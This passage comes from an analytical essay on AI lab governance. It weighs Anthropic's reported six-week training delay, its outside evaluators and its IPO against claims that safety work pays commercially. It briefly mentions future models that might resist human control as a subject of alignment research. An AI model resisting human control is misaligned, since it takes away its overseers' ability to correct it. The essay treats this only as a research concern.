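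Even the 90-day version would not necessarily cost a lab any sales, because the rule limits research, not release. The 14-day version would cost even less. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that the 14-day version would gain only 84 days over six generations of models, and argues that a company that might destroy the world should delay regardless of what its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

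At the same time, Anthropic made larger sacrifices. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and moved staff to security and monitoring. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" when leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

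These decisions are the best evidence against a strong version of the energy argument. Anthropic made them around the time it was buying generators, and its committed spending due in the coming year averages about $8 billion every six weeks. Neither its energy work nor its contracts prevented a delay. The company delayed even though it had dropped its promise to do so nine months earlier, so the written policy was a poor guide to what its leaders would do.

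But the delay may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems. Anthropic has been short of computing power, and it can use chips to serve customers when it isn't using them to train a new model. The company gave safety and security as its reasons, and outsiders can't check whether the shortage made the decision easier.

It is also unclear whether safety staff asked for the delay. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend it if safety and security progress is unsatisfactory in January. The decision whether to extend it will be more informative if the company explains who judged the progress and whether anyone disagreed.

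Outside evaluators may strengthen a safety team's influence. Anthropic has given them access similar to an employee's, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. An evaluator who agrees with the safety team makes the team's warnings harder to dismiss. But executives could come to rely on the evaluators' approval, which would make the internal team easier to replace.

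### Does safety sell?

Amodei argues that a lab can profit from being careful and that its rivals will then copy it. The main example in the November essay is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies usually become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. Amodei adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

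Business customers might, because a bank that lets an AI agent handle its accounts wants one that follows instructions, protects data and resists attacks. If safety work helps to win such customers, safety staff gain some of the influence that sales departments had in Perrow's industrial firms. Customers could also make a lab's promises enforceable. Sharma advises companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice of material changes to the protections they were promised and, where possible, for a right to leave.

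The drawback is that customers reward the safety work they can see. They benefit from fewer errors and better security, but much less from research into models that might one day resist human control. A team whose budget depends on sales would find it harder to recommend holding a model back. Bank risk officers and finance chiefs similarly gained rank by helping their companies grow, and some became less willing to object.

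Customers may also want less caution. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press, in the article ABC News carried, that competition from Chinese models that answer almost anything could lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink some of their safeguards. Customer pressure, which had helped the safety team, would then work against it.

Anthropic presents itself to investors as a company focused on safety. When its shares began trading on November 19, Amodei said that an "obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Its shares rose by about 8% on the morning it announced the training delay. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently didn't consider a six-week delay disastrous.

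Both views of safety and sales are probably right about different kinds of work. Commercial demand gives safety teams support for security, monitoring and reliability, but much less for long-term alignment research or for delays that only help people outside the company. Mythos and the training delay suggest that Anthropic will sometimes accept a cost for the second kind of work, but it did so while its revenue was growing by about half in a single quarter. A lab protecting long-term research through a year of falling revenue would be much stronger evidence.
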